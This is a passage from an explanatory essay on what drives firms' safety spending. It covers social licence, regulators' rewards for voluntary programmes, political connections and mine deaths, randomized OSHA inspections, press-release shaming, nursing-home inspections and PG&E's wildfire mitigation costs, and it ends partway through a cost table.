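
Vanclay still defends the concept, provided communities grant the licence and companies don't simply claim to have it. He also warns that a lack of protest doesn't prove consent. People may keep quiet because they depend on the mill for work, or because they don't know what it discharges.

### What the theory predicts about safety spending

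Regulators are important in the theory, but they are only one of three audiences. If an agency became more lenient while neighbours and customers stayed watchful, the theory predicts that a prominent company would cut its safety spending only partly, while a small trucking firm would cut it much more. If regulators alone drove spending, both would make large cuts.

In this theory, measured risk affects spending when managers or others who matter to the firm respond to it, rather than through a licence of its own. Officials may write it into a permit, and investors may worry about the cost of an accident. Gunningham and colleagues point out that without the earlier publicity about dioxin, its discovery in mill discharges would have been a footnote in an obscure scientific journal, though the hazard would have been the same. Managers at another mill, which thousands of motorists passed every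 day, were concerned about a plume that was 99.5% water. They knew that condensers to remove the steam would bring no economic benefit, but thought that they would protect the mill's "business licence". The theory therefore predicts that firms will spend too little on serious dangers that nobody notices and too much on harmless things that look bad.

These predictions are useful, but the theory can also explain almost any result after the fact, because a researcher can appeal to any of the three licences, their interactions or the managers' attitudes. If a mill spends heavily, the researcher can infer that its social licence is demanding. One mill in the study faced active community groups, possible lawsuits and strong opposition to a new waste dump, but still refused to engage with its critics, which the theory explains by management style. If a firm does more than any rule requires, the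 researcher can say that it may be anticipating a stricter rule, and if the rule never comes, that the firm guessed wrong.

A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring social pressure before looking at the spending. The pressure may be impossible to score exactly, but a researcher can count complaints, local environmental groups, export sales to Europe or the number of people who can see the mill from their office. The researchers did something similar when they classified management styles before analysing the pollution data. A prediction based on such measures could turn out to be wrong, so it would test the theory.

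In *Testing the Influence of Various "Licenses" in Motivating Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Rorie (2013) set the legal, social and economic pressures on a firm in advance by writing them into randomly generated scenarios. Environmentally minded businesspeople read about a manager who broke environmental rules or went beyond them, and said how likely they would be to do the same. The pressures had mixed effects on their answers. What respondents thought they personally stood to gain or lose predicted the answers better. Rorie also pooled earlier studies of how real firms had behaved, and these gave more support to the link between outside pressure and breaking the rules. The results from real firms probably deserve more weight, because people responding to a scenario don't have to spend a real company's money.

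## What do good relations with regulators buy, and can they replace safety?

A regulator's good opinion can influence a firm's safety spending only if that opinion benefits the firm. The most obvious possible benefit is a faster permit, because a company that wants to build or expand a plant loses money every month it waits. If a new production line would earn $2 million a month, a permit that arrives three months early is worth $6 million.

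Decker (2003), in *Corporate Environmentalism and Environmental Statutory Permitting*, measured how long American agencies took to issue permits for new sources of air pollution and new industrial discharges into water. Plants and firms with fewer violations got permits for major projects sooner. For changes to existing plants, the agencies looked mainly at whether the company had obeyed the law. Voluntary pollution control did matter for new plants, which had no record to check.

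Decker wanted to explain why so many firms obey environmental law when inspections are infrequent and penalties low. He found that compliant firms get permits faster, which is a plausible reason to comply, but the study doesn't show that firms comply for that reason. A firm that obeys the law because it fears lawsuits will also build up a clean record, and may get a faster permit without having expected one.

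Agencies may not be rewarding a company's compliance record when they issue its permits sooner. The Roosevelt Institute's *Choosing between Environmental Standards and a Rapid Transition to Renewable Energy* (2023) attributes most delays in American federal environmental reviews to causes such as thin staffing, poor coordination between agencies and incomplete applications. A company with a competent environmental department probably breaks fewer rules and also fills in its forms properly, so its permits would come sooner even if nobody looked at its record. Some delays have little to do with the applicant. Decker found that local unemployment affected them, and Liu (2025) found that a history of litigation lengthened permit reviews for renewable energy projects by 21 days on average, and by 206 days after rulings that went against the permit.

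Decker's results also suggest that going beyond compliance does little to speed up an existing plant's next permit. The plant would still want a margin of safety like the pulp mills' to protect its record, but spending beyond that margin needs another explanation.

### Fewer inspections

Regulators may leave cooperative firms alone. In 1991 the EPA started the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies faced no legal penalty for ignoring their pledges. The agency said that members would get no relief from normal enforcement, and Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* reported the same assurance.

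In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) followed 319 manufacturing firms and their 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. Before the programme, inspectors visited about 32% of members' plants and 25% of other firms' plants in a typical year. Once it was running, they visited 30% of members' plants and 28% of the others. After allowing for differences such as firm size, location, earlier emissions and past violations, Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 membership had lowered a plant's chance of an inspection by 26% and its chance of an enforcement action, such as a violation notice or a lawsuit, by 44%.

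The drop in inspections is better evidence of a reward than the drop in enforcement actions. Enforcement actions could have fallen because members broke fewer rules, but regulators choose where to send most inspectors.

Firms also seem to have expected the reward. About half the firms in the sample joined, and those that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. A wish to impress customers explains less, since firms that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join than others, and the programme brought so little publicity that researchers had trouble getting a list of members.

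Members reduced their pollution, and Innes and Sam attribute to the programme a cut equal to more than 45% of members' average 1990 emissions. They also cite two earlier studies, one of which put the cut at under 19%, while the other found that it disappeared after allowing for changes over time that affected all firms. Innes and Sam estimate that at least 70% of the effect came in the programme's first year, before inspections had clearly fallen. Members may have made the cheapest cuts first, or done enough to look cooperative and then stopped.

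Regulators are also more lenient with some firms that report their own violations. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, a company that promptly discloses and corrects a violation can have the penalty reduced or waived if it also takes steps to prevent a repeat and to keep checking its own compliance. The agency never promised such companies fewer inspections, but *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites official documents that left that possibility open.

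In a later version of the study, Toffel and Short (2008) compared 688 plants that had reported their own violations with thousands that had not. They matched the plants by industry and by their inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. Relative to the other plants, those that reported themselves saw inspections fall by 17% and accidental releases of toxic chemicals fall by 20%.

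Those averages hide a large difference between plants with good and bad records:

| Change after a plant reported itself, compared with similar plants that did not | Clean recent record | Recent violations |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 23% fewer | No clear change |
| Accidental toxic releases | 23% fewer | No clear change |

The inspectors therefore eased off at the plants that were getting safer and kept watching the ones that weren't. They don't seem to have taken self-reports at face value. Toffel and Short concluded in the 2011 published version that the relief was warranted. A plant that reports itself may have new managers who would have reduced accidents anyway, but this is less likely because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

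Toffel and Short explain the difference with the theory of signals. A regulator can't easily see how carefully a plant checks itself, so the plant does something visible to show that it is careful. This tells the regulator something only if careless plants find it too expensive to copy. Let *R* be the value of the reward, *g* the cost of the signal to a careful plant and *b* its cost to a careless one. Only careful plants will send the signal if

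*g < R < b*

Suppose fewer inspections are worth $1 million to a plant, and to qualify for them it must audit itself and fix whatever it finds. This costs a careful plant $0.5 million and a careless one $3 million, so only the careful plant takes part, and the inspector can safely focus on other plants. If a plant could instead qualify by submitting a plan that costs $50,000 to write, both would take part, and the inspector couldn't tell from participation which one is careful.

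Regulators can also check a firm's record before rewarding it. OSHA exempts members of its Voluntary Protection Program from routine inspections, but admits only workplaces with low injury rates and a thorough safety programme. A workplace that wants this exemption has to reduce its injuries or record fewer of them.

### Doing enough to avoid a law

A whole industry may also spend on safety to stop the government from passing a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), and Lyon later summarised it in the magazine *Regulation* (2003). Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so if an industry voluntarily fixes the worst of a problem, the rest may not be worth a campaign.

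In an invented example, a new law would remove 100 tonnes of pollution. Campaigners value each tonne at $1 million, and getting the law passed would cost them $60 million, so they have good reason to campaign. If the industry voluntarily removes slightly more than 40 tonnes, the law would add less than $60 million of benefit, and the campaigners turn to something else. The industry then avoids the cost of removing almost 60 tonnes.

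If the campaign would cost $90 million instead, the industry needs to remove only a little over 10 tonnes. The pollution is just as harmful in both cases, but the industry spends much less when its opponents are weak. So if relations drive safety spending, an industry can take real safety measures whose size has little to do with the risk.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argue the public is unlikely to lose from such a bargain, because campaigners can still push for a law if the industry does too little. Their argument is less reassuring for dangers that only the industry's engineers understand, since campaigners may not know about them.

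The theory predicts that firms will take more voluntary action where environmental groups are strong. Innes and Sam tested this using membership of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. Firms in states with more members per head were more likely to join the 33/50 programme, and 1% higher membership was associated with roughly 0.3% lower emissions. The estimate is imprecise. People in those states may also complain more to the plants directly, so the result doesn't show whether firms were responding to fear of a new law or protecting their social licence.

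The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-known attempt to forestall regulation. A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and a later survey found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as they trusted tobacco companies. The American trade association made its members adopt common safety and environmental codes. Its president, Fred Webber, later called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate". But Toffel and Short, citing King and Lenox's work on the programme, describe it as an example of self-regulation that was associated with worse performance.

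Companies can also use voluntary action to seek stricter law. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont offered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, by 1999. Its offer showed governments that the change was affordable, and two years later they agreed to phase out the chemicals completely by 2000. The tighter rule benefited the ozone layer, and Lyon points out in *Regulation* that DuPont, which had a substantial lead in making the substitutes, gained more from it than any other company.

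### Late joiners

When an industry avoids a law by acting together, even companies that contribute nothing benefit, which gives a company a reason to join the effort in name only. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho looked for such companies among American electricity suppliers in the Climate Challenge Program, an agreement with the US Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gases. The department said openly that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary. Each supplier set its own target, faced no penalty for missing it and could leave at any time.

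Of the 133 suppliers in the study, 61 joined by the official ceremony in March 1995, another 21 joined later and 51 stayed out. The early joiners reduced their carbon dioxide per unit of electricity significantly more than non-members, but members as a whole did not. Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimate that a typical supplier that joined early would have gone from 0.67 tons per megawatt-hour in 1995 to 0.42 in 2000, if nothing else had changed. They found no comparable improvement among the late joiners.

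The early joiners had more at stake with the authorities. They spent more on regulatory proceedings and operated in states whose members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws. They had also spent a larger share of their budgets on environmental protection before the programme began, and wanted credit for it if the government later imposed limits. The late joiners had previously spent less on environmental protection than even the companies that never joined.

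A company that joined late and then did little may have wanted to avoid standing out. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined. By October 1996 the government was already advertising the large cuts that members had promised, so a late joiner could share the credit without attracting much attention.

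With only 21 late joiners, the results could depend on a few companies. The early joiners may also have been planning cleaner power stations anyway, so the programme may not have caused their cuts. Either way, membership was a poor guide to which companies were reducing their emissions, and a regulator that rewarded all members equally would have rewarded many that did very little to reduce them.

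### Favour without safety

A firm that joins late at least has to sign something, but a firm with powerful friends may be able to get lenient treatment without even appearing to be safe.

In April 2010, a coal dust explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Official investigators partly blamed the political power of the mine's operator, Massey Energy. The mine's record of violations qualified it as a "flagrant" violator, yet federal officials had never classified it as one. The investigators wrote that an operator who disliked an inspector's decision could simply call a state official or the governor's office. An inspector who expects such a call may ignore a hazard.

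Shcherbakova (2021), in *Mining for Favors*, tested whether political influence has this effect across American mining, using data from 2000 to 2018 that did not include Massey. Shcherbakova used lobbying on mine safety laws as a sign of influence. Companies that lobbied had more inspections, citations, accidents and deaths than companies that didn't. This is weak evidence about the effect of influence, because bigger companies have more of all of these and a company in trouble with inspectors has more reason to lobby.

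Shcherbakova therefore looked for something that made companies lobby more without affecting the safety of their mines, and settled on whether a member of Congress from a company's state sat on the committees that oversee workplace safety. Such a seat raised the chance that a company lobbied on mine safety by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 14.5%. Seats on committees with no role in workplace safety had no clear effect. Bertrand and colleagues similarly used committee seats to detect political motives in corporate charity.

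The lobbying reduced citations from about seven per inspection to five, but it didn't reduce the number of inspections. When a company contested a fine, the average reduction rose from 28% to 61%, even though the judges have jobs for life and should be safe from political pressure. Shcherbakova suggests that officials under pressure from Congress may have presented weaker evidence. Altogether, a company's expected penalty costs fell by about 30%, or $26,700 a quarter.

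That is a small sum for a company large enough to lobby, and it seems unlikely to change how the company runs its mines. The missing citations could matter more, because a mine has to fix any hazard an inspector cites. Two fewer citations per inspection may therefore leave two hazards unfixed.

There are good reasons to doubt the study's most alarming result, that death rates rose by about 40% after companies lobbied. A simpler analysis compared the same companies when they lobbied and when they didn't, and found no effect on deaths. The increase appears only when the study uses the committee seats to estimate lobbying's effect, and those seats changed lobbying very little. The seats could also have affected safety in other ways, for example if a committee member helped local mines without anyone lobbying.

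The arithmetic behind the 40% figure also has a problem. The figure describes a rise from about one death per million hours of work to 1.4. At 2,000 hours a year, one death per million hours would mean that one worker in 500 dies every year, far too many for modern American mining. On the transformed scale used in the regression, the average death rate was 0.027 and the estimated effect of lobbying was 0.318, almost twelve times the average, which is hard to believe. The results on citations and fines are more credible than the size of the effect on deaths, and the study gives at most a hint that influence makes mines more dangerous.

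Evidence from China supports the same conclusion. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Fisman and Wang found that workers in dangerous industries died at two to three times the rate at companies whose senior executives had previously held high government posts as at other companies. The pattern also held when a company gained or lost connections, so lasting differences between companies, such as deeper mines, can't fully explain it.

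Fisman and Wang also found that connected companies had fewer reports of major safety violations than other companies in years without a fatal accident, but just as many in years with one. Connections therefore seem to have protected companies from costly safety demands before a fatal accident, but to have helped them little afterward.

A company might still hire a former official while it is expanding or taking on riskier work, and that change, rather than the hire, would raise its death rate. Fatal accidents are also so rare that a few bad ones can affect the estimates, and companies may not report every death. But the link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety officials had to meet safety targets to win promotion. It is hard to see why promotion rules would matter if connected companies merely did more dangerous work.

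### Safety work and the safety of work

Most firms that want a regulator's approval have no former minister on the board, but they can produce paperwork. In *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019), Rae and Provan distinguish safety work from the safety of work. Safety work is what an organisation does in the name of safety, including audits, risk assessments, training sessions, meetings and reports. The safety of work is the prevention of injuries to the people doing the job. Safety work may help prevent injuries, but an organisation can do a great deal of it without making anyone safer.

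Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds. Physical safety work changes the workplace, for instance by putting a guard on a machine. Administrative safety work creates rules and procedures. Social safety work expresses the organisation's commitment to safety, for example when a manager opens a meeting with a safety message. Demonstrated safety work shows outsiders, including regulators, that the organisation is safe.

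The distinction helps explain how symbolic compliance can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A safety manager who spends the week preparing for an audit and the inspector who reads the result can both sincerely believe that the work protects people. An audit has a deadline and a pass mark, whereas nobody can observe an accident it may have prevented, so the manager can more easily justify the audit than check whether it did any good. The cheap audits in Gujarat were an extreme case because the auditors also reported false readings.

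Self-reporting can turn into the same kind of activity. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90% of the violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy concerned reporting and record-keeping. They suggest that some companies may disclose trivial violations to distract inspectors from serious ones, but paperwork errors may simply be the easiest violations to find and fix. Toffel and Short's results are somewhat reassuring because accidental releases fell at the plants with clean records, though disclosure doesn't seem to have reduced accidents at the plants with recent violations.

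Demonstrating safety is sometimes useful, because a regulator who visits once a year has to rely partly on documents. But if a company can earn the reward with documents alone, its managers have a reason to spend the next dollar on them, just as the imaginary plant bought an alarm panel for its front gate instead of replacing its pipes.

### When a safety measure looks like a confession

Good relations can also discourage a firm from spending to reduce a danger it already knows about. By building a new protection, the firm reveals that the old one was inadequate, and the regulator may ask why the plant was running without the new one.

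This happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the site, far higher than the plant could withstand. It did not build new defences. In March 2011 a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO at first said that nobody could have foreseen such a wave. In October 2012 its internal reform task force admitted that the company could have prepared better. The task force said the company had feared that admitting a need for better protection against severe accidents might force it to shut its reactors until the work was finished. TEPCO had also worried about alarming local residents and helping its opponents in court.

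The task force was writing with hindsight, and TEPCO had reason to be candid because it wanted to regain enough trust to restart other reactors. Some of its engineers had also doubted the 2008 calculation. Even so, the company had little to gain from inventing this motive. Shcherbakova lists Fukushima among the disasters that people have blamed on regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Even a captured regulator might have closed a plant over an admitted weakness, because courts, local governments and voters would also have learned of it, and their anger could have forced the regulator to act.

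A firm in this position has more to weigh than the cost of the repair. Let *c* be that cost and *dL* the accident losses it would save, as before. Let *a* be the chance that the authorities respond to the repair by closing the plant for a time, and *S* what the closure would cost. The firm will go ahead if

*dL > c + aS*

Replacing the pipes at the imaginary plant looks worthwhile because it would save $1.0 million a year and cost $0.8 million. But if the work brings a 5% chance of a shutdown costing $10 million, the expected cost rises by $0.5 million to $1.3 million, and the plant will not replace them. Its managers might be able to replace some pipes in secret, but they could not hide the construction of a sea wall.

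Fines, like the threat of closure, can give companies good reason not to measure their risks. A well-known example from the 1990s is the brewer Coors, which faced a fine in Colorado for pollution that its own audit had uncovered. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* describes how companies then demanded protection, because they were paying for problems that regulators might never have found. In response, several states let companies keep their audits confidential, and the EPA introduced its Audit Policy.

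A regulator can also make silence more expensive. Let *h* be the chance that a hidden hazard comes to light, and *P* the penalty for having hidden it. The firm will then make the repair if

*dL + hP > c + aS*

If the plant keeps quiet, a 10% chance of discovery and a $6 million penalty give it an expected penalty of $0.6 million. That outweighs the threat of a shutdown, so the plant replaces its pipes. Lower penalties for firms that report hazards work best alongside higher penalties for firms that hide them, because a firm that expects nobody to find the hazard may still keep quiet.

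Wanting a regulator's favour therefore tends to make a company safer when officials can check the results, punish concealment more than candour, and have something to lose if people get hurt. It works against safety when a company can get the same treatment with a signature, a thick report or a telephone call to a politician. Rare disasters are the hardest case. A plant that leaks every month soon has a record that an inspector can read, but a nuclear power station with an inadequate sea wall can operate for forty years without a flood. For most of that time, its record will look as good as that of a station that spent more to build a proper wall.

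## When regulators press harder, do firms spend more, and are people safer?

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen businesses in dangerous industries. Levine and colleagues used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections. Injuries at the inspected firms fell 9.4% compared with similar firms that had no random inspection, and the cost of those injuries fell 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, as long as the researchers could follow it.

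Costs fell by a larger percentage than injuries did, so the average cost per injury fell by about 18%. Serious injuries may have fallen the most, although a few expensive claims can change a cost figure a lot.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator. The logs can mislead because inspectors often find them incomplete and order firms to keep better ones, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if actual injuries do not. After the federal regulator, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled.

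Levine and colleagues didn't have the list from which the agency drew its names, so they built the comparison group themselves, matching firms by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. A US Department of Labor review of the study therefore rates the causal evidence as only "moderate", though it notes that the two groups had similar injury records and trends beforehand. None of the earlier OSHA studies that Levine cites used random selection.

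### Jobs, sales and closures

By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had gone out of business, a difference that could easily be chance. Employment, payroll and sales grew slightly more at the inspected firms, but those differences could also be chance. The employment estimate is fairly precise and makes a fall of more than about 0.5% unlikely. The sales estimate is much less precise and is consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. A firm could have spent 1% or 2% of its sales on safety after the inspection without a detectable effect on these results.

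Some of that spending probably paid for itself. Injury claims at these firms cost an average of $25,253 a year, so a 26% cut saves about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. Levine told Congress that the full saving to an employer and its insurer was between $98,000 and $197,000, but most of this comes from executives' survey estimates of indirect costs such as lost production. If the repairs cost less than they saved, the firms had been neglecting measures in their own interest, and the inspectors corrected their misjudgment of risk.

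Other repairs cost a firm more than they save it. Watson compares two chemicals found on construction sites. Protecting workers from lead often takes little more than washing their clothes, and the average fine is $12 per worker. Methylene chloride requires breathing and air-filtering equipment at $4,000 to $9,000 a unit, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. Plants with small fines later did better than unfined ones, but plants fined more than $100 per worker were about 70% more likely to close. Only about 1% of plants close in a normal year, so this still means few closures, and the estimate is imprecise. The plants with large fines may also have been badly run in other ways. Even so, some plants could have lost jobs despite "no detectable job loss" on average.

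### Naming violators in the local paper

In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It didn't announce the rule publicly. A plant fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA publicizes the first fine. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cut-off to measure how the publicity affected other workplaces nearby.

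OSHA's releases described the violations in some detail. When the agency fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, its release mentioned missing guardrails and improper wiring and suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture. The *Gainesville Times* ran the story the same day.

*Regulation by shaming* (Johnson, 2020) reports that after OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within about three miles. Serious accidents also became less common there. The paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. A 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the number depends heavily on the method, but even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

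The improvement happened only in areas with strong unions, where workplaces improved whether or not they were unionized themselves. If managers had become more afraid of OSHA, or had read about a missing guardrail and gone to check their own, we would expect some improvement in areas with weak unions too. Johnson concludes that employers worried that their workers might use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Watson's results give this some support, because heavily fined plants had to pay new employees 4.4% more. But areas with strong unions may differ in other ways. Workers there might be more willing to call in an inspector, for example, which would make the threat from OSHA more serious.

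So a regulator can put pressure on a firm through other people, much as angry neighbours put pressure on a pulp mill through its regulator. Measured risk doesn't explain why the nearby workplaces improved, because the danger there had not changed when the newspaper came out. But their managers may have cared more about keeping staff than about their standing with OSHA.

Pollution fines may reduce violations more directly. Johnson cites a 2005 study by Shimshack and Ward, who found that when the EPA fined one plant, violations fell substantially across the state. Inspections that ended without a fine had no detectable effect. Shimshack and Ward think the fines gave the regulator a reputation for toughness, which other plants took into account.

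### What the firms spent

None of these results show how much firms spent. Outsiders can measure injuries and violations more easily than safety budgets, which companies seldom publish. Injuries might fall because a firm bought new equipment, or only because a supervisor started enforcing a rule about gloves.

Regens, Seldon and Elliott (1997), in *Modeling compliance to environmental regulation*, studied purchases of pollution-control equipment between 1973 and 1991 by the American manufacturing industries most sensitive to environmental regulation. They found that the EPA's enforcement budget was an important determinant of how much those industries invested. They also examined the politics behind the budget, which can change even when the harm from pollution does not.

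The finding is weaker evidence than the California lottery. It covers only 19 years, during which Congress passed several environmental laws. A new law or growing public concern could have raised both the agency's budget and companies' investment. Buying equipment also does not prove that the air got cleaner, although new equipment did bring the largest cuts at the pulp mills.

Evidence from nursing homes comes closest to tracing the effect of inspections through staff spending to patients, because homes must report every employee's hours from payroll records. Chen and Dillender found that, at the peak of an inspection, nurse hours rose by about a quarter of the normal difference between a weekday and a weekend. The extra hours add a meaningful cost, but it is a small part of what a home spends on staff.

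Some homes also improved their staffing ratios by having fewer patients. On the peak day, admissions fell by 9%. The number of patients who left temporarily rose by 4%, and most of them stayed in a hospital before returning to the same home. An inspector would see more nurses per patient in either case, but moving frail patients to a hospital to improve the ratio does little to make them safer.

The inspectors' citations had mixed results. Chen and Dillender followed 14 kinds of violation for which they could measure the relevant care. After some citations, care improved within about three months and stayed better. Citations with vaguer criteria and lower fines did little. Homes hardly responded when a neighbour was cited, whereas workplaces did respond when they read about a neighbour in an OSHA press release.

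### When pressure achieves less

OSHA began work in 1971. *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation* (Viscusi, 1979) concluded that OSHA's penalties were too low to give firms an effective financial incentive. Levine lists Viscusi's study among several older ones that found no link between inspections and injuries.

Viscusi also pointed out that workers may respond to a safer workplace by taking less care. Suppose a new guard on a machine would prevent ten injuries a year if everyone worked as before. If workers speed up and have four more injuries, injuries fall by only six. Viscusi's model predicts that low and moderate penalties still make work safer overall, but that very severe ones might make it less safe.

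Viscusi's pessimism is compatible with the California results. He asked whether the threat of a penalty makes firms invest, whereas Levine used the lottery to measure what happens after an inspector visits. A visit can bring orders and advice as well as a fine. Levine's method can't measure how the threat of inspection affects firms that aren't inspected, and most workplaces go many years without a visit.

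The case for more inspections is harder to make for pipelines. After a gas explosion killed eight people in San Bruno, California, in 2010, Congress increased funding for federal inspections and raised the maximum fines. Stafford (2013), in *Will Additional Federal Enforcement Improve the Performance of Pipelines in the U.S.?*, examined whether these were the right measures by comparing enforcement in 2006–2008 with accidents in 2009 and 2010 for the 344 operators with at least 100 miles of pipeline.

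Stafford found no convincing evidence that federal inspections or fines made pipelines safer. Operators that had faced larger proposed fines later had more incidents, even after allowing for their earlier record. However, operators that had faced more government enforcement cases later had fewer injuries and lost less oil and other liquid, though they did not have fewer incidents overall. One possible reason is that a case can end in an order to replace a section of pipe. An operator can't avoid that repair by paying a fine, even when a fine would be cheaper.

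All of these results warrant caution because regulators pay more attention to dangerous operators, and Stafford could find no random element in the inspections to correct for this. Disasters are also rare. In 2010 only seven of the 344 operators reported any injuries, and one accounted for 51 of the roughly 64 injuries. A single explosion can therefore change the apparent effect of enforcement on injuries.

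The fines were also tiny compared with the damage. In 2010, federal regulators assessed about $4.5 million in penalties, while pipeline incidents caused almost $1.4 billion in property damage. An operator that wasn't already worried about the damage would have little reason to worry about the fines. State fines may be more effective. Stafford's later study of gas pipelines, *Pipeline Performance and Safety in a Federal System*, found that state fines significantly reduced both incidents and property damage.

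### More care, or more honesty?

French nuclear power stations must report their own departures from safety standards to the national regulator, which also audits them. Since 2006, local commissions of elected officials and knowledgeable residents have monitored the stations too. The commissions can investigate safety problems and inform the public but can't give orders to a plant (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017, *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*). The commissions' budgets vary by place and year, so researchers can compare plants under closer and looser local monitoring.

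A plant's incident record depends on both the number of incidents that happen (*N*) and the share that the plant declares (*q*), so the number on record is *qN*. If a plant has 100 incidents a year and declares 60% of them, its record shows 60. If under closer monitoring it has 80 incidents and declares 75%, the record still shows 60, although the plant has become safer and more honest. A plant that had the same number of incidents but hid more of them would appear to improve.

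In *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, an early version of the research, Bizet found that plants reported significantly fewer incidents when their commission had a larger budget. Bizet recognised that transparency and safety efforts could both have affected the count. In the later paper, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque tried to separate the two, using records going back to 1978. They concluded that local monitoring made plants significantly better at reporting but had little or no direct effect on safety.

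We would expect this if firms respond to what their monitors can see and do. A commission of local residents can notice that a plant failed to mention a leak, but it probably can't judge the state of a valve, and it has no power to order a repair. French plants were also already under strict national supervision, so they may have had few cheap improvements left to make. Honest reports still have some value, because the national regulator learns about problems it might have missed.

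A monitor with legal powers seems to make more difference. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen found that American nuclear plants farther from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents, and that their employees had less training for emergencies. Training takes staff time, so the second result is also some evidence about spending. But the more distant plants may be in remote places where it is hard to recruit experienced engineers, which could explain both results.

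### Surprise inspections that are less of a surprise

If firms respond to pressure mainly when they expect a visit, the timing of visits should matter as well as their number. Gandhi and colleagues found that effort in the nursing homes they tracked rose and fell with the inspection cycle, as did patients' chances of survival. They estimate that raising effort by one standard deviation lowers deaths by 5.4%.

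They then built a model of how a home chooses its effort and used it to simulate other inspection schedules. The model implies that the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year, or 57 for every 1,000 inspections. Increasing inspections by 25% would save about 25% more lives. Unpredictable timing would save 10% more with no extra inspections, while fixed dates would save almost 13% fewer.

Unpredictable timing helps because the first small increase in the chance of an inspection raises effort the most. In an invented example, a home makes no extra effort when the chance of an inspection that week is zero, 8 units when it is 2%, and 10 units when it is 4%. If the chance is zero for half the year and 4% for the other half, the home averages 5 units. If it is 2% every week, the home averages 8 units with the same number of inspections.

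The regulator also uses inspections to learn about each home's quality, and irregular visits leave longer gaps in that information. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the regulator would know 2.7% less in an average week. These numbers come from a simulation, and homes might adapt in ways the model doesn't include.

The inspections save a considerable number of lives, an estimated 886 a year, but that is fewer than one for every 1,000 of the more than 1.2 million Americans who live in nursing homes. This suggests that most of the care would continue without inspectors, whether because of professional standards, lawsuits, competition for patients or the government's other powers over the homes.

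### Fear, learning and things that last

The California lottery shows that a regulator can change what firms do even when the danger hasn't changed. This supports the relations explanation, though some firms may have acted because the inspector taught them about a hazard rather than because they feared a fine.

The five-year improvement in California may depend more on what the firms bought than on what they learned. Fear of an inspector ought to fade, but a guard bolted onto a machine stays in place after it does, whereas a nursing home has to pay for an extra nurse every day. A lasting improvement is therefore good evidence of learning only when the firm has to keep paying for it. By the same reasoning, occasional pressure may be enough to get a plant to install equipment, but keeping up staffing and training takes steady pressure.

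In each case where people became safer, the authority examined something closely connected with harm, such as unguarded machines or the care of frail patients. A manager who fixed these things only to avoid trouble still prevented injuries. The French commissions could mainly influence what plants reported, and reporting was what improved.

OSHA has recently been pressing less hard. Its inspections fell by 20% between April and September 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, and its citations for wilful violations fell by 42%, according to internal figures that Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller (2026) report in *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement*. This decline should test whether firms spend on safety mainly out of fear of the regulator. If they do, they should begin to spend less. Even then, injuries may not rise quickly, because the machine guards that firms installed in earlier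 years will still be in place.

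## Do firms put safety money where the measured risk is?

Few firms publish their risk estimates, so outsiders can seldom check whether a firm's safety spending matches the risks it has measured. California's power companies must publish theirs, and before they can charge customers for a wildfire programme, they must estimate how much risk it will remove and what it will cost.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to most of northern and central California. Its equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. About 25,000 miles of its power lines are in areas where fires are most dangerous. The two main ways PG&E can make a line safer are to bury it or to replace the bare wire on its poles with insulated wire, which is less likely to start a fire when a branch hits it.

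By PG&E's estimates, burying a line removes about 98% of its fire risk and insulating it removes 67%. Burying costs about $4 million per mile of overhead line, and insulating costs about $930,000. Insulating therefore removes about three times as much risk per dollar.

Borden (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Eric Borden*, compared the two programmes using PG&E's data on projects from 2020 to 2026:

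| | Burying | Insulating |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.9 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Overhead miles treated | 559 | 981 |
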